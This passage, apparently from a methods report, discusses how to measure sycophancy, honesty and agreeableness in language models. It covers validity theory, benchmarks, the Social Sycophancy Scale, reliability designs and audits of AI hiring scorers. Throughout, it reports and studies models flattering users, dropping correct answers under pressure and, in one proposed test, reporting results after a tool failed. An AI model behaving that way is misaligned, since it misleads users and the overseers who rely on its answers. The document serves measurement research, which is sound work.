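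In 2004 the psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues gave a trait realist definition of validity, under which a test is valid if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because heat makes the mercury expand. A sycophancy test would meet it if something inside models makes them defer to users, and models with more of it get higher scores as a result. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the definition to language models.

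This standard is hard to meet even in research on people. Cognitive scientists began to argue in 1974 that working memory was distinct from short-term memory, and building the case took decades of experiments. Sühr and colleagues note that models are easier to experiment on, since researchers can alter a model's parameters or training data and see whether the score changes as predicted. Some evidence of this kind already exists for sycophancy. In a 2025 study described by Ye and colleagues, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement and praise have separable representations inside models, and that researchers could steer each one independently. This is close to the causal evidence that Borsboom's definition requires, but it suggests that what most people call sycophancy is two attributes. It also doesn't show that these representations explain why one company's model defers more than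 another's.

Other people would do without traits. A developer that wants to know how often its model gives way to users can draw conversations at random and count. Similarly, an employer can give typists a typing test without a theory of what typing ability is. The statistical argument, which Freiesleben and Zezulka set out for benchmarks in general, doesn't refer to a trait. If each sycophantic answer scores 1 and every other answer 0, the sample average (16 ÷ 200, or .08) estimates the average over all conversations of that kind. The estimate is sound if the test conversations are independent of the model, which normally rules out training on them, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough.

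The score can depend heavily on what counts as "conversations of that kind". Suppose a model gives way in 2 per cent of conversations about work and 20 per cent of conversations about personal life. If a third of the test conversations are personal, the overall rate is 8 per cent. If half are personal after release, the rate is 11 per cent, and the model breaks the developer's limit even though it hasn't changed. Language testers treat this as a separate step, called domain description, and ask for evidence that the tasks represent the activities in the domain and cover them thoroughly. This is harder for AI developers than for most examiners because people find new uses for each new model. Developers who rely on sampling don't need a theory of what causes sycophancy, but they still have to define the situations and decide which answers count as sycophantic.

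Freiesleben and Zezulka regard Borsboom's and Kane's accounts as compatible, since Borsboom's concerns what has to exist and Kane's how to judge the evidence. In practice, the choice between them depends on the claim. A good sample is probably enough for a decision about familiar uses, but it helps much less with situations nobody has sampled, such as a chatbot's first month of managing users' email. Anyone predicting behaviour there has to assume that whatever caused the behaviour in the test will also operate in the new setting, and a cause that carries over in this way is most of what people mean by a trait.

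### What the three names cover

Honesty has at least three meanings in discussions of models. Suppose a user asks for the date of a battle. In one sense, the model is honest if it gives the true date. In another, it is honest if it gives the date it believes is correct, so a model that has learned the wrong date and repeats it is mistaken but honest. In a third, it is honest if its confidence is calibrated, so that about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are true.

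A model can easily do well on one of these meanings of honesty and badly on another. A model that knows more will give more true answers, so its "honesty" score will rise even if it is just as willing to deceive. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and claims 60 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, though 40 of its answers are false. To measure whether a model says what it believes, an evaluator needs separate evidence of its beliefs, such as its answer when nobody is pressing it. The honesty-humility trait that psychologists rated in the mock traineeship interviews also includes fairness, which none of these meanings covers.

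Studies use the word "sycophancy" for even more forms of behaviour. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviour by what the model was responding to and how openly it did so. The table shows how many papers studied each kind, and a paper can count more than once.

| | Factual claims | Opinions | The user's abilities or character | The user's feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, such as dropping a correct answer or flattering the user | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
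| Indirect, such as leaving an error unmentioned or softening criticism | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

A model can do well on one kind of sycophancy and badly on another. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which challenges a model's factual answers, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks for excessive validation in personal advice. If both benchmarks measured a single trait, at least one would have to be badly wrong. Ye and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the benchmarks measure different behaviours, and that training a model to stand firm on facts may not change how it comforts people. A California bill, SB 1119, would define excessive sycophancy by its likely effect on users' autonomy and decisions, which neither benchmark measures.

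Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem, they disagreed about how sycophantic each behaviour was. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of only .184, which means that less than a fifth of the variation in ratings came from differences between the behaviours. The average of all 106 experts' ratings had a reliability of .960, because averaging cancels out individual disagreements. The standard formula gives (106 × .184) ÷ (1 + 105 × .184) = .960. But a benchmark's marking criteria usually come from a few authors, so the lower figure is the better guide to how far another team's criteria might differ.

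The experts disagreed mostly about behaviour directed at the user as a person. They rated open forms, such as unwarranted praise, at 1.15 on average, but indirect forms, such as a deferential tone, at 0.14. For behaviour directed at the user's opinions and claims, they rated open and indirect forms almost the same (1.13 and 1.20).

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule for separating sycophancy from ordinary kindness. An answer is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer a worse guide to the truth. The answer can get worse in several ways, including weaker factual grounding, misplaced certainty and a missing correction. In one of their examples, a user complains that an adviser is overreacting and that the introduction to a paper is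 ready for a top conference. A reply that praises the introduction and suggests another check before submission is supportive, while one that calls the adviser too cautious and tells the user not to bother revising is sycophantic.

The written rule is clear, and three people who applied it to 48 examples agreed fairly well on the final verdict (Krippendorff's alpha of .67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed least, at .46, on whether the user had expressed anything for the model to align with, although that looks like the easiest of the three questions. Li and colleagues describe this as a feasibility pilot, and the rule would need a much larger trial before anyone relied on it.

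Agreeableness is harder to separate from sycophancy because people generally want it. A considerate colleague who finds a mistake in a report will point it out kindly, while a sycophantic one will say the report is wonderful. Both might get full marks on a questionnaire item about being kind to others. Evaluators have theoretical reasons to expect some correlation between the two traits, particularly as Ye and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic. They should therefore say in advance how large a correlation would be too large. If the sycophancy and agreeableness scores rank every model in the same order, one of them is redundant or mislabeled.

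### The Social Sycophancy Scale

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) tried to measure sycophancy in conversations that have no right answer, such as those about relationships or moral dilemmas. They drew nine possible aspects of sycophancy and 30 questionnaire items from dictionary definitions and earlier research. They asked 291 people to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot on each item from 1 to 5.

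To find out which items belonged together, they used factor analysis. This looks for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together and treats each group as the sign of an underlying factor. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. After a second study with 291 more people and different conversations, the researchers had eight items in three groups:

- Uncritical Agreement has three items, on whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with it or questioned the user's assumptions. The last two count in reverse.
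- Obsequiousness has three items, on excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement has two items, on enthusiasm for the conversation and for engaging with the user.

A third study, with 295 people, broadly confirmed the three groups. Three factors fit the ratings much better than one, although one common measure of fit was slightly outside its accepted limit.

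Some of the researchers' choices changed what the scale covers. Several dictionaries define sycophancy as *insincere* praise, and the first set of items included some about sincerity. The researchers dropped these because they caused statistical problems and were inconsistently related to the other items. That is a reasonable way to get a consistent scale, but it removes something many people consider central to the word. None of the agreement items measures whether the agreement was justified. A chatbot that agrees with a user's plan to apologise to a friend they have hurt will score high on Uncritical Agreement, even though this is good advice.

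To test the scale, the researchers used conversations with chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user's view. In the second study, people rated the agreeing chatbots 4.09 on average and the challenging ones 2.70. Dividing the difference of 1.39 by the typical spread of ratings, about .60, gives a Cohen's *d* of 2.32, which is very large. In the third study, *d* was 1.57. The researchers then had three language models rate all 838 conversations in the pool, and *d* rose to between 3.53 and 5.09, depending on the model and the facet.

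The language models rated the two kinds of chatbot further apart than people did, but their ratings within each group also varied less, which also increases *d*. Their higher figures are therefore not evidence of better measurement. The results for Excitement are more worrying. People's ratings of enthusiasm differed only modestly between the two kinds of chatbot (*d* of .46 and .50), while the language models' ratings differed far more (3.56 to 3.72). Most likely, each model's overall assessment of a chatbot affected its rating on every item, which psychologists call a halo effect. Rehani and colleagues had each model rate each conversation only once and did not establish how closely the models agree with one another.

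The main problem with the comparison is that a chatbot instructed to agree and flatter will probably also sound warmer than one instructed to challenge people. A questionnaire about warmth or politeness could therefore separate the two groups very well too. The size of *d* shows that the scale responds to the instructions, but not which of their effects it picked up. Testing discriminant validity requires measures of other traits, although Rehani and colleagues present this comparison as such a test. The results for other traits are mixed. Sycophancy scores correlated with perceived agreeableness at .47 in the second study and .26 in the third, and with perceived empathy at .32 and .24. These correlations are low enough to suggest that the scale measures more than niceness, but they come from the same people rating the same conversations, half of them with chatbots instructed to be contrary.

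A better test would vary warmth and agreement separately, with four chatbots: warm and agreeing, warm and disagreeing, cold and agreeing, cold and disagreeing. Scores on a good sycophancy scale should rise with unwarranted agreement and be largely unaffected by warmth. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses part of this design. Its sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots had identical instructions on tone and differed only in how they should respond to people's views. Researchers would still need to check that users found the chatbots equally warm, since a chatbot that has to disagree can have a different tone even with the same instructions.

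### Five levels of validation

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, provide better evidence that people can tell warmth and sycophancy apart. They used five levels of response instead of two extremes. The AI criticises the user's perspective at level 0, is neutral at level 1, offers moderate support at level 2, takes the user's side and praises them at level 3, and glorifies them at level 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the responses to descriptions of conflicts at work and in personal life, and three experts checked that the levels were distinguishable. The study had 502 valid participants for the work conflicts and 501 for the personal conflicts.

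Participants rated each response on six items about sycophancy, such as whether the AI was siding with them just to please them, and separately on trust, competence and warmth. Perceived sycophancy rose with the level, especially between levels 2 and 3. Ratings of trust and competence increased from criticism to neutral or moderately supportive responses, then fell as the praise became excessive. Warmth usually peaked at level 2 and then declined, but in personal conflicts about relationships it rose again at level 4.

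In most conditions, the sycophancy and warmth ratings moved in opposite directions above level 2, so the sycophancy items were not simply measuring warmth. Comparing only the two extremes could not have revealed this. The exception, users in distress over a relationship, also matters because excessive validation might do these users the most harm, and they may experience it as kindness.

The study still has a version of the earlier confound, because the descriptions of the levels change in tone as well as validation, from "corrective" at level 0 to "effusive" at level 4. The items were also very consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was .94), partly because of the design. When responses range from criticism to worship, scores on almost any items about flattery will rise and fall together. The same items might be less consistent on the narrower range of answers that ordinary chatbots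 give. Participants were also reading about somebody else's conflict, so the study can't show how flattery feels to the person receiving it.

### Human questionnaires and measurement invariance

Psychologists have used Big Five questionnaires to measure agreeableness in people for decades. Whether the scores mean the same thing for a model depends on measurement invariance. A test has this property if two respondents with the same level of the trait are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, *F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*), where *F* is the distribution of the answer *X*, *ξ* is the level of the trait and *g* is the group.

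Psychologists usually test this with a simple model of each item:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

If the loadings differ between groups, the item is a better sign of the trait in one group than in the other. If the baselines differ, respondents with the same trait level get different scores across groups. For example, if a developer trained a model to say that it loves helping people, the model's baseline on "I go out of my way to help people" would be higher however it behaves. An agreeableness score of 4.6 for that model and 3.7 for the average person would then be very weak evidence of which is more agreeable.

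Average scores that match those of humans are no more informative. Sühr and colleagues point out that people's average Big Five scores in one large reference sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. If there are equal numbers of each, its average is 3, which is within the human range.

To test the loadings, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 one hundred times and compared its answers with published data from 470 people. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In people, its loading on openness was .60, so openness accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in answers (.60 squared). In GPT-4 the loading was .25, or about 6 per cent, and the item was almost as strongly related to neuroticism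 (.24) and conscientiousness (−.21). The researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answer to each of them never varied.

This is weaker evidence against traits in models than it appears, because the human loadings describe differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 loadings describe differences between 100 runs of one model. If one very consistent person filled in the questionnaire a hundred times, the small variations in their answers probably wouldn't form five neat factors either, but that wouldn't show that the person had no personality. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. They also report that the inventory failed the test when researchers gave the model different personas to create more variation. With either approach, interpreting a model's score with the human scoring key relies on a factor structure that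 the evidence doesn't support.

However, a language model can learn much of the human factor pattern when researchers train it to. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) describes models trained to answer questionnaires as human respondents would. On the same 60-item inventory, which the models hadn't seen in training, their factors had an average congruence of about .80 with the human ones, where 1 means identical patterns of loadings. Psychologists usually want at least .85 before they call two factors fairly similar. In the model with detailed results, only openness reached that level, and neuroticism was lowest at .74. Such training is useful for simulating surveys, but it doesn't show that an ordinary assistant's answers about itself follow the human pattern. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested ordinary models with a questionnaire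 written for language models and found no correlations between its factors and Big Five scores that survived statistical correction.

Invariance can also fail between two models, on behavioural tests as well as questionnaires. When a user in a test prompt insists on the wrong date for a battle, a model that never learned the right date may agree out of ignorance. A small model could therefore score as more "sycophantic" than a large one simply because it knows less history. Developers can avoid this by first asking each model for the date without any pressure, then comparing the models only on questions that both got right.

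## Testing whether the score repeats

Once an evaluator has defined sycophancy and chosen a test, the next step is to find out how much the score would change if the test were repeated. The developer in the earlier example counted 16 sycophantic answers out of 200. With different phrasing, a different judge model or a different week, the count might have been 9 or 25 without any change in the model's character. Reliability therefore depends on what the evaluator allows to vary between measurements.

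| What can change | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Sampling: the same prompt can get different answers | Run each prompt several times at the settings users get, and report the share of runs that show the behaviour |
| Wording of the prompt | Write several versions, have two people confirm that they mean the same, and compare the scores |
| Order and labels of the options | Reverse or shuffle the options, and swap letters for numbers |
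| System prompt: standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message | Repeat the test with no system prompt and with several typical ones |
| Language | Translate the prompts, have a bilingual speaker check them, and run each several times in every language |
| Judge model | Have several judge models score the same saved answers, and have people score some of them |
| Model version | Record the exact version and date, and repeat a fixed set of prompts on a schedule |

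Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. Evaluators can easily measure this variation by repeating each prompt, but some hide it by taking one answer per prompt with the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness, at zero. The model then always picks the most likely next word. A model that gives way in 20 per cent of its answers can then score 0 per cent, because its most likely answer is to stand firm. For this reason, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, took 20 answers per question. Results can also vary at temperature zero. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites tests at that setting in which accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

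### Why more runs can't replace more prompts

Suppose an evaluator gives the same sycophancy prompts to many models, runs each prompt several times, and splits the variance in the scores into three parts. The figures here are invented:

- Between models: .04. Some models are more sycophantic than others on average.
- Model by prompt: .12. One model gives way on the history question and another on the poem.
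- Residual: .24. The same model answers the same prompt differently from run to run.

Only the .04 is what the evaluator wants to measure. Averaging over prompts shrinks the .12, and averaging over all the answers shrinks the .24. With *p* prompts run *r* times each,

reliability = .04 ÷ (.04 + .12/*p* + .24/(*p* × *r*)).

Each design below uses 100 answers per model, so they all cost about the same.

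| Prompts | Runs of each | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | .1200 + .0024 | .25 |
| 5 | 20 | .0240 + .0024 | .60 |
| 20 | 5 | .0060 + .0024 | .83 |
| 100 | 1 | .0012 + .0024 | .92 |

Repeated runs can't replace varied prompts. Even with a million runs of a single prompt, reliability would stay at .25, because more runs don't shrink the .12. The evaluator would also have trouble noticing this, because if all the models took the one-prompt test again, with another 100 runs each, the two sets of scores would correlate at .16 ÷ .1624, or about .99. That correlation means the models will respond to this one prompt in the same way tomorrow, but it is very little help in predicting how they will respond to a different prompt. The agreeableness model in the mock interviews had a similar problem, since its scores repeated at .85 but barely agreed with their counterparts.

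The last design has the highest reliability, but with one run per prompt the evaluator can't separate the .12 from the .24. Repeating each prompt a few times in a pilot is worthwhile because it lets the evaluator estimate how large each part is.

Psychologists call this approach generalisability theory, and researchers now apply it to judge models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example with simulated data, in which three judge models rate 120 written requests using four wordings of the same instructions. Ratings from a single judge with a single wording were highly consistent across five runs (.91 to .94). When other judges and wordings were treated as equally acceptable, the reliability of one rating was .74. Repeating that rating five times raised reliability only to .78, while four ratings spread over two judges and two wordings reached .88.

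Messing analysed the safety benchmark AILuminate using answers from four models. Differences involving the choice of judge model accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judges' instructions on its own accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost. Five wordings with eight repeats cut it by only about 5 per cent more, at 120 times the cost. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the variance between judges was about 13 times the variance between one judge's repeated runs. An evaluator who adds runs without first running a pilot is therefore probably reducing the smallest source of error, although adding judges won't remove a bias that all of them share.

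### The ceiling on correlations

Unreliable scores also weaken every correlation that involves them. The earlier correction for the interview raters allowed for noise in only one of the two measures. The full correction for attenuation, as psychologists call it, allows for both:

corrected *r* = observed *r* ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Since two traits can't correlate at more than 1, the observed correlation can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose an evaluator compares the invented sycophancy scores with a measure of flattery in real use that has a reliability of .60. Even if sycophancy fully determines flattery, the ceiling is √(.25 × .60), or .39, for the one-prompt test and .71 for the test with 20 prompts. An observed correlation of .30 with the one-prompt test becomes .77 when corrected for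 unreliability, so the traits could be strongly related even though the observed figure looks discouraging.

The correction is accurate only if the reliabilities used in it are accurate. An evaluator who used the .99 from rerunning the same prompt would get .39 instead of .77, and would probably conclude that the test had little to do with real flattery. The .77 also applies only to a perfectly reliable test, which no evaluator has. The relevant figure for predicting what a particular model will do from its actual score is still .30.

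Low reliability can also make discriminant evidence look better than it is. A weak correlation between sycophancy and agreeableness scores might mean that the traits are distinct, or that one of the scores is mostly noise. Readers can't tell which unless the evaluator reports the reliability of both scores.

A high corrected correlation doesn't rule out bias. In Kishore's simulation, the judge models' average scores correlated at .88 with the average human ratings, and the reliabilities were .93 and .87, so the corrected correlation is .88 ÷ √(.93 × .87), or .98. Yet Kishore had built in a tendency for the judges to reward length, and finding it took a separate check.

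### Personality scores from résumés

In 2020 and 2021, researchers at New York University ran this kind of test on two commercial products, Humantic AI and Crystal, which predicted job seekers' personalities from their résumés or LinkedIn profiles (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022, *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*). Using material from 94 graduate students, they changed one thing at a time, such as the file format, and checked whether the students kept the same rank order. They adopted a common standard for tests used to make decisions about individuals, a correlation of at least .90 and preferably .95.

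Crystal scored people on four traits from a model called DiSC, whose publisher doesn't recommend it for hiring. Its scores for the same résumés submitted as PDFs and as plain text correlated at .82 for dominance, .83 for influence, .92 for steadiness and .91 for conscientiousness. Two students' steadiness scores rose from around 30 with plain text to around 60 with a PDF, and two others' roughly halved. Because scores changed in both directions, the typical score barely moved, and comparing averages would have missed the changes. Humantic AI's scores were consistent between PDF and Word files, with correlations of at least .98.

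Crystal also gave exactly the same scores when the researchers resubmitted the same résumés a month later. An employer who checked only that would have found the test perfectly repeatable and missed the effect of file format, just as an evaluation that uses only one prompt misses the effect of changing the prompt. One weakness in the evidence on format is that the researchers scored the PDFs four months before the plain text. They ruled out a software update because the scores had been stable for a month, but that doesn't rule out an update at some point in the four months.

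The source of the text mattered much more than the format. Crystal's scores from résumés and from LinkedIn profiles correlated at only .23 to .53. Humantic AI's correlated at .18 to .71, but these figures were probably inflated, because the software seemed to take information from LinkedIn whenever a résumé linked to it. Among the 27 students whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn, the correlations ran from −.31 to .30. Some disagreement is expected because people write differently on LinkedIn, but both products let employers rank one applicant's résumé against another's profile, which makes sense only if the scores are interchangeable.

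### Nine language models as interviewers

A more recent audit, *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), tested nine language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as scorers of job interviews. The models rated answers to ten common questions, such as "Tell me about yourself", on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". The researchers varied the employer and the seniority of the job, and repeated each rating 10 to 50 times, for a total of 4,600 ratings.

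The models gave most answers the same rating. They rated 77.2 per cent "Leaning Hire", 14.0 per cent "Leaning No Hire", 8.4 per cent "Hire" and 0.4 per cent "Strong Hire", and never chose "No Hire". The audit summarises this as 2.03 effective categories, meaning that the ratings were about as varied as if the models had used two categories equally often. The figure is *e* raised to the power of .707, which is the sum of each category's share multiplied by the natural logarithm of that share, with the minus sign dropped.

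Retest reliability ranged from .16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to .85 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Agreement between the models (Krippendorff's alpha) was .52, below the .67 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions.

These figures look terrible, but the choice of answers may explain part of them. All ten came from a popular online list of recommended answers, one for each question. Reliability compares the differences between answers with the noise in scoring them, so a set of similarly good answers will produce a low figure even for a careful scorer. Psychologists call this range restriction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how large the effect can be. In simulations, a judge that made errors on 4.72 per cent of its verdicts had a reliability of anywhere from .01 to .68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.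 (This was reliability across the items of a checklist, but the same principle applies to retests.)

The audit's own results contain signs of this. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same rating on every repeat for 60 to 80 per cent of the answers, depending on the run, yet its retest reliability was only .34. Gemini 3 Flash did so for only 20 per cent, yet its reliability was .73. The difference is that Gemini spread its ratings out and GPT-5.4 mini gave nearly everything "Leaning Hire". For a rough check, square the standard deviation of each model's average ratings across questions, and divide by that square plus the square of the standard deviation between repeats:

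- GPT-5.4 mini: .13² ÷ (.13² + .147²) = .44
- Gemini 3 Flash: .68² ÷ (.68² + .369²) = .77

If GPT-5.4 mini kept its own small amount of noise but had Gemini's spread, it would reach about .96. That doesn't make it a good interviewer. It may have correctly rated ten decent answers, or it may rate any answer "Leaning Hire". To find out, researchers would have to add terrible, mediocre and outstanding answers to each question and see whether the ratings spread out. Having only one answer per question also undermines the audit's claim that the same answer gets different ratings depending on the question, because the answer changed whenever the question did.

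Range restriction can't explain everything. GPT-5.4 Pro rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4 mini rated the same answers "Leaning Hire" every time. An employer who switched from one model to the other would get the opposite recommendation.

Employers could act on an AI system's recommendation only if it stays the same when the candidate's answer is reworded. Alsayed (2026) tested this rule in *When AI Should Not Decide*, using 216 invented interview answers written in sets of three that were meant to convey the same evidence in different words. The rule withheld 11 recommendations, 10 of which had agreed with reference judgements produced with AI help. Most of the withheld recommendations were therefore probably fine, but an employer might accept losing them to avoid rejecting someone for their phrasing.

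### How much wording matters in character tests

Models' answers to personality questionnaires can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) had 13 small open models answer as five different invented people. They wrote five versions each of the person's description, the instructions, the questionnaire items and the option labels, intended to mean the same thing. On a Big Five questionnaire, switching between equivalent prompts moved the answers by roughly half a point to one point on a five-point scale. Changing the instructions or the labels (from 1–5 to A–E, say) usually mattered more than rewording the items. For a substantial share of items, these changes explained more of the variation in answers than which person the model was playing.

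The order of the questions can also affect the score. In *CAPE* (2025), two older GPT models kept almost the same Big Five profile whatever the order, while the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats such shifts as failures of parallel-forms reliability, the agreement between two versions of a test that should be interchangeable. It cites a study in which trivial changes, such as relabelling the options, could make models change their answers more than 70 per cent of the time.

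Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring instead of the model. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models six tests of knowledge and reasoning, using 12 prompt templates. Many earlier studies used rigid scoring, which looks for an exact string or compares the probabilities of the options. This can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Under rigid scoring, Gemma 2's score on one science test ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, depending on the template. When a judge model decided whether each answer was right, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to about half a point. The correlation between the rankings of four models under different templates rose from .30 to .92.

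This is a good argument, and it applies directly to questionnaires scored in the same rigid way. Schwager and colleagues inferred answers from the probabilities of the option labels, and they acknowledge that these can differ from what a model would write. But the problem didn't entirely disappear even in Hua and colleagues' study, which used questions with correct answers. When people marked a sample of the answers, the verdict still varied across the 12 templates for 27 per cent of questions.

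A better scorer also can't correct for a prompt that changes the behaviour itself. Gupta and colleagues examined SycEval, a benchmark that challenges models' factual answers. Its developers had reported that models gave way more often when the user objected before the model answered than when the user objected afterwards. However, in the milder versions, only the early objection named a specific answer. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the share of replies matching the user's claim by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and set-up. When both objections named an answer, SycEval's result reversed in three of five comparisons. The effect also appeared in free-form answers scored by a judge model, so rigid scoring can't be the whole explanation.

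The researchers then moved an instruction about the format of the answer from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, one small model gave way to the objection 19 percentage points more often and another 8 points less often. This is the model-by-prompt variance from the invented example. A developer who used only one placement could easily rank the two models in the wrong order. However, the two instructions weren't worded identically. The models in the study were also all small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones.

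Evaluators shouldn't treat every difference between prompts as error. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models the same situations in eight versions. In some versions the user sounded confident, asked for reassurance or described distress, and in one the prompt told the model to judge independently. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models more sycophantic. Huang and colleagues measure how changeable a model is by the share of pairs of versions in which the verdicts differ. If a model is sycophantic in two of the eight versions, the verdicts differ in 12 of the 28 pairs, for a score of .43. A model that is sycophantic in all eight scores 0, so the score is useful only alongside the overall rate of sycophancy.

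A model that gives way when a user is upset may be sycophantic in the ordinary sense. Averaging over the eight versions would hide that, although averaging over eight punctuation styles would lose nothing of interest. Before running the test, evaluators should write down which changes should not affect the behaviour and which may affect it as part of the trait.

### Languages, interfaces and new versions

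Translation can change both the answers and whether the model answers at all. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. Repeat runs in one language were highly consistent for most models, but switching languages shifted the profiles. The models gave no usable answer to 17 per cent of items in English and 9 per cent in Chinese after up to five attempts. The researchers also compared two sets of instructions, but they used the first in April and the second in June. They acknowledge that the models may have changed in between, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

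For sycophancy, *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) proposes counting the prompts on which a model agrees with the user in only one language. That count needs a baseline, because chance alone can produce such prompts. If a model agreed at random 10 per cent of the time in every language, then with six languages and one answer in each, it would agree in exactly one language on 6 × .10 × .90⁵, or 35 per cent, of prompts. Running each prompt several times per language would show whether the model keeps agreeing in the same one.

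A model can also behave differently depending on how people access it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional thinking, OpenAI's models behaved very differently in the chat product than through the API. Their behaviour through the API also changed sharply between mid-August and early October, although the model names stayed the same. Such a change may be a real change of character, in which case the old score was right when it was measured but is now out of date.

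To recognise a real change in a model, evaluators need to know how much its score varies when the model has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from 2023 in which researchers asked the same version the same questions again. The answers differed 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time. A difference between versions has to be clearly larger than that to be evidence of a real change.

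*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) also compares how much models drift with how much they differ from one another. After 25 days, ratings of presidential actions by Gemini and three Claude set-ups had moved by .46 to .62 points on average, while most differences between models on the same day were .67 to .88. Two settings of Claude Opus differed by only .38, less than either had drifted, so their ranking might not hold for a month. Evaluators who use a judge model should also have it rescore some of last month's saved answers. If those scores have moved, the judge has changed, whether or not the model under test has.

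## Separating the trait from the method of measurement

A sycophancy score can be almost perfectly repeatable and still depend mostly on the type of test used. A model trained to describe itself as an ideal assistant may give the same flattering answers about itself on a questionnaire every week, regardless of how it behaves with users. To separate the trait from the method, an evaluator can build a multitrait-multimethod matrix, as the mock-interview researchers did.

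### Nine scores for every model

A practical design for model character has three traits and three methods. The table gives one possible measure for each combination.

| | Questionnaire | Scripted test | Judged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Agreement with "I tell users when I haven't checked something" | A tool fails, and the evaluator counts how often the model reports a result anyway | A judge model rates how candid the model is about its mistakes in a long task |
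| Sycophancy | Agreement with "I change my answer when users object" | A user insists on a wrong date, and the evaluator counts how often the model drops a correct answer | A judge model rates unwarranted praise in a conversation about a business plan |
| Agreeableness | Agreement with "I go out of my way to help people" | Another AI agent asks for help that would cost the model points, and the evaluator counts how often it helps | A judge model rates how considerate the model is towards a frustrated user |

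The evaluator collects all nine scores for, say, 40 models and correlates every pair of scores across the models. That makes 36 correlations:

- 9 compare the same trait measured by different methods.
- 9 compare different traits measured by the same method.
- 18 compare different traits measured by different methods.

The methods should share as little as possible apart from the trait, so each cell needs its own prompts, and the judge model shouldn't simply read transcripts of the scripted tests. Having the judge rate each trait in a separate call helps limit halo effects. For sycophancy, the judge could use the eight-item scale that Rehani and colleagues developed.

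Evaluators should check the signs of the correlations before averaging them, because the usual indices ignore minus signs in correlations between different traits, which can hide a problem. A model whose answers describe an ideal assistant will score high on honesty and agreeableness and very low on sycophancy. If models differ mainly in how strongly they do this, sycophancy and agreeableness will correlate negatively on the questionnaire, although research on training models to be warm suggests a positive correlation.

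Ignoring the signs of correlations also inflates their average in small samples. With 25 independent models, the absolute correlation between two unrelated scores will average about .16.

### An invented example

Suppose that an evaluator fills in the matrix and finds these averages, which are invented:

- Same trait, different methods: .30
- Different traits, same method: .55
- Different traits, different methods: .20

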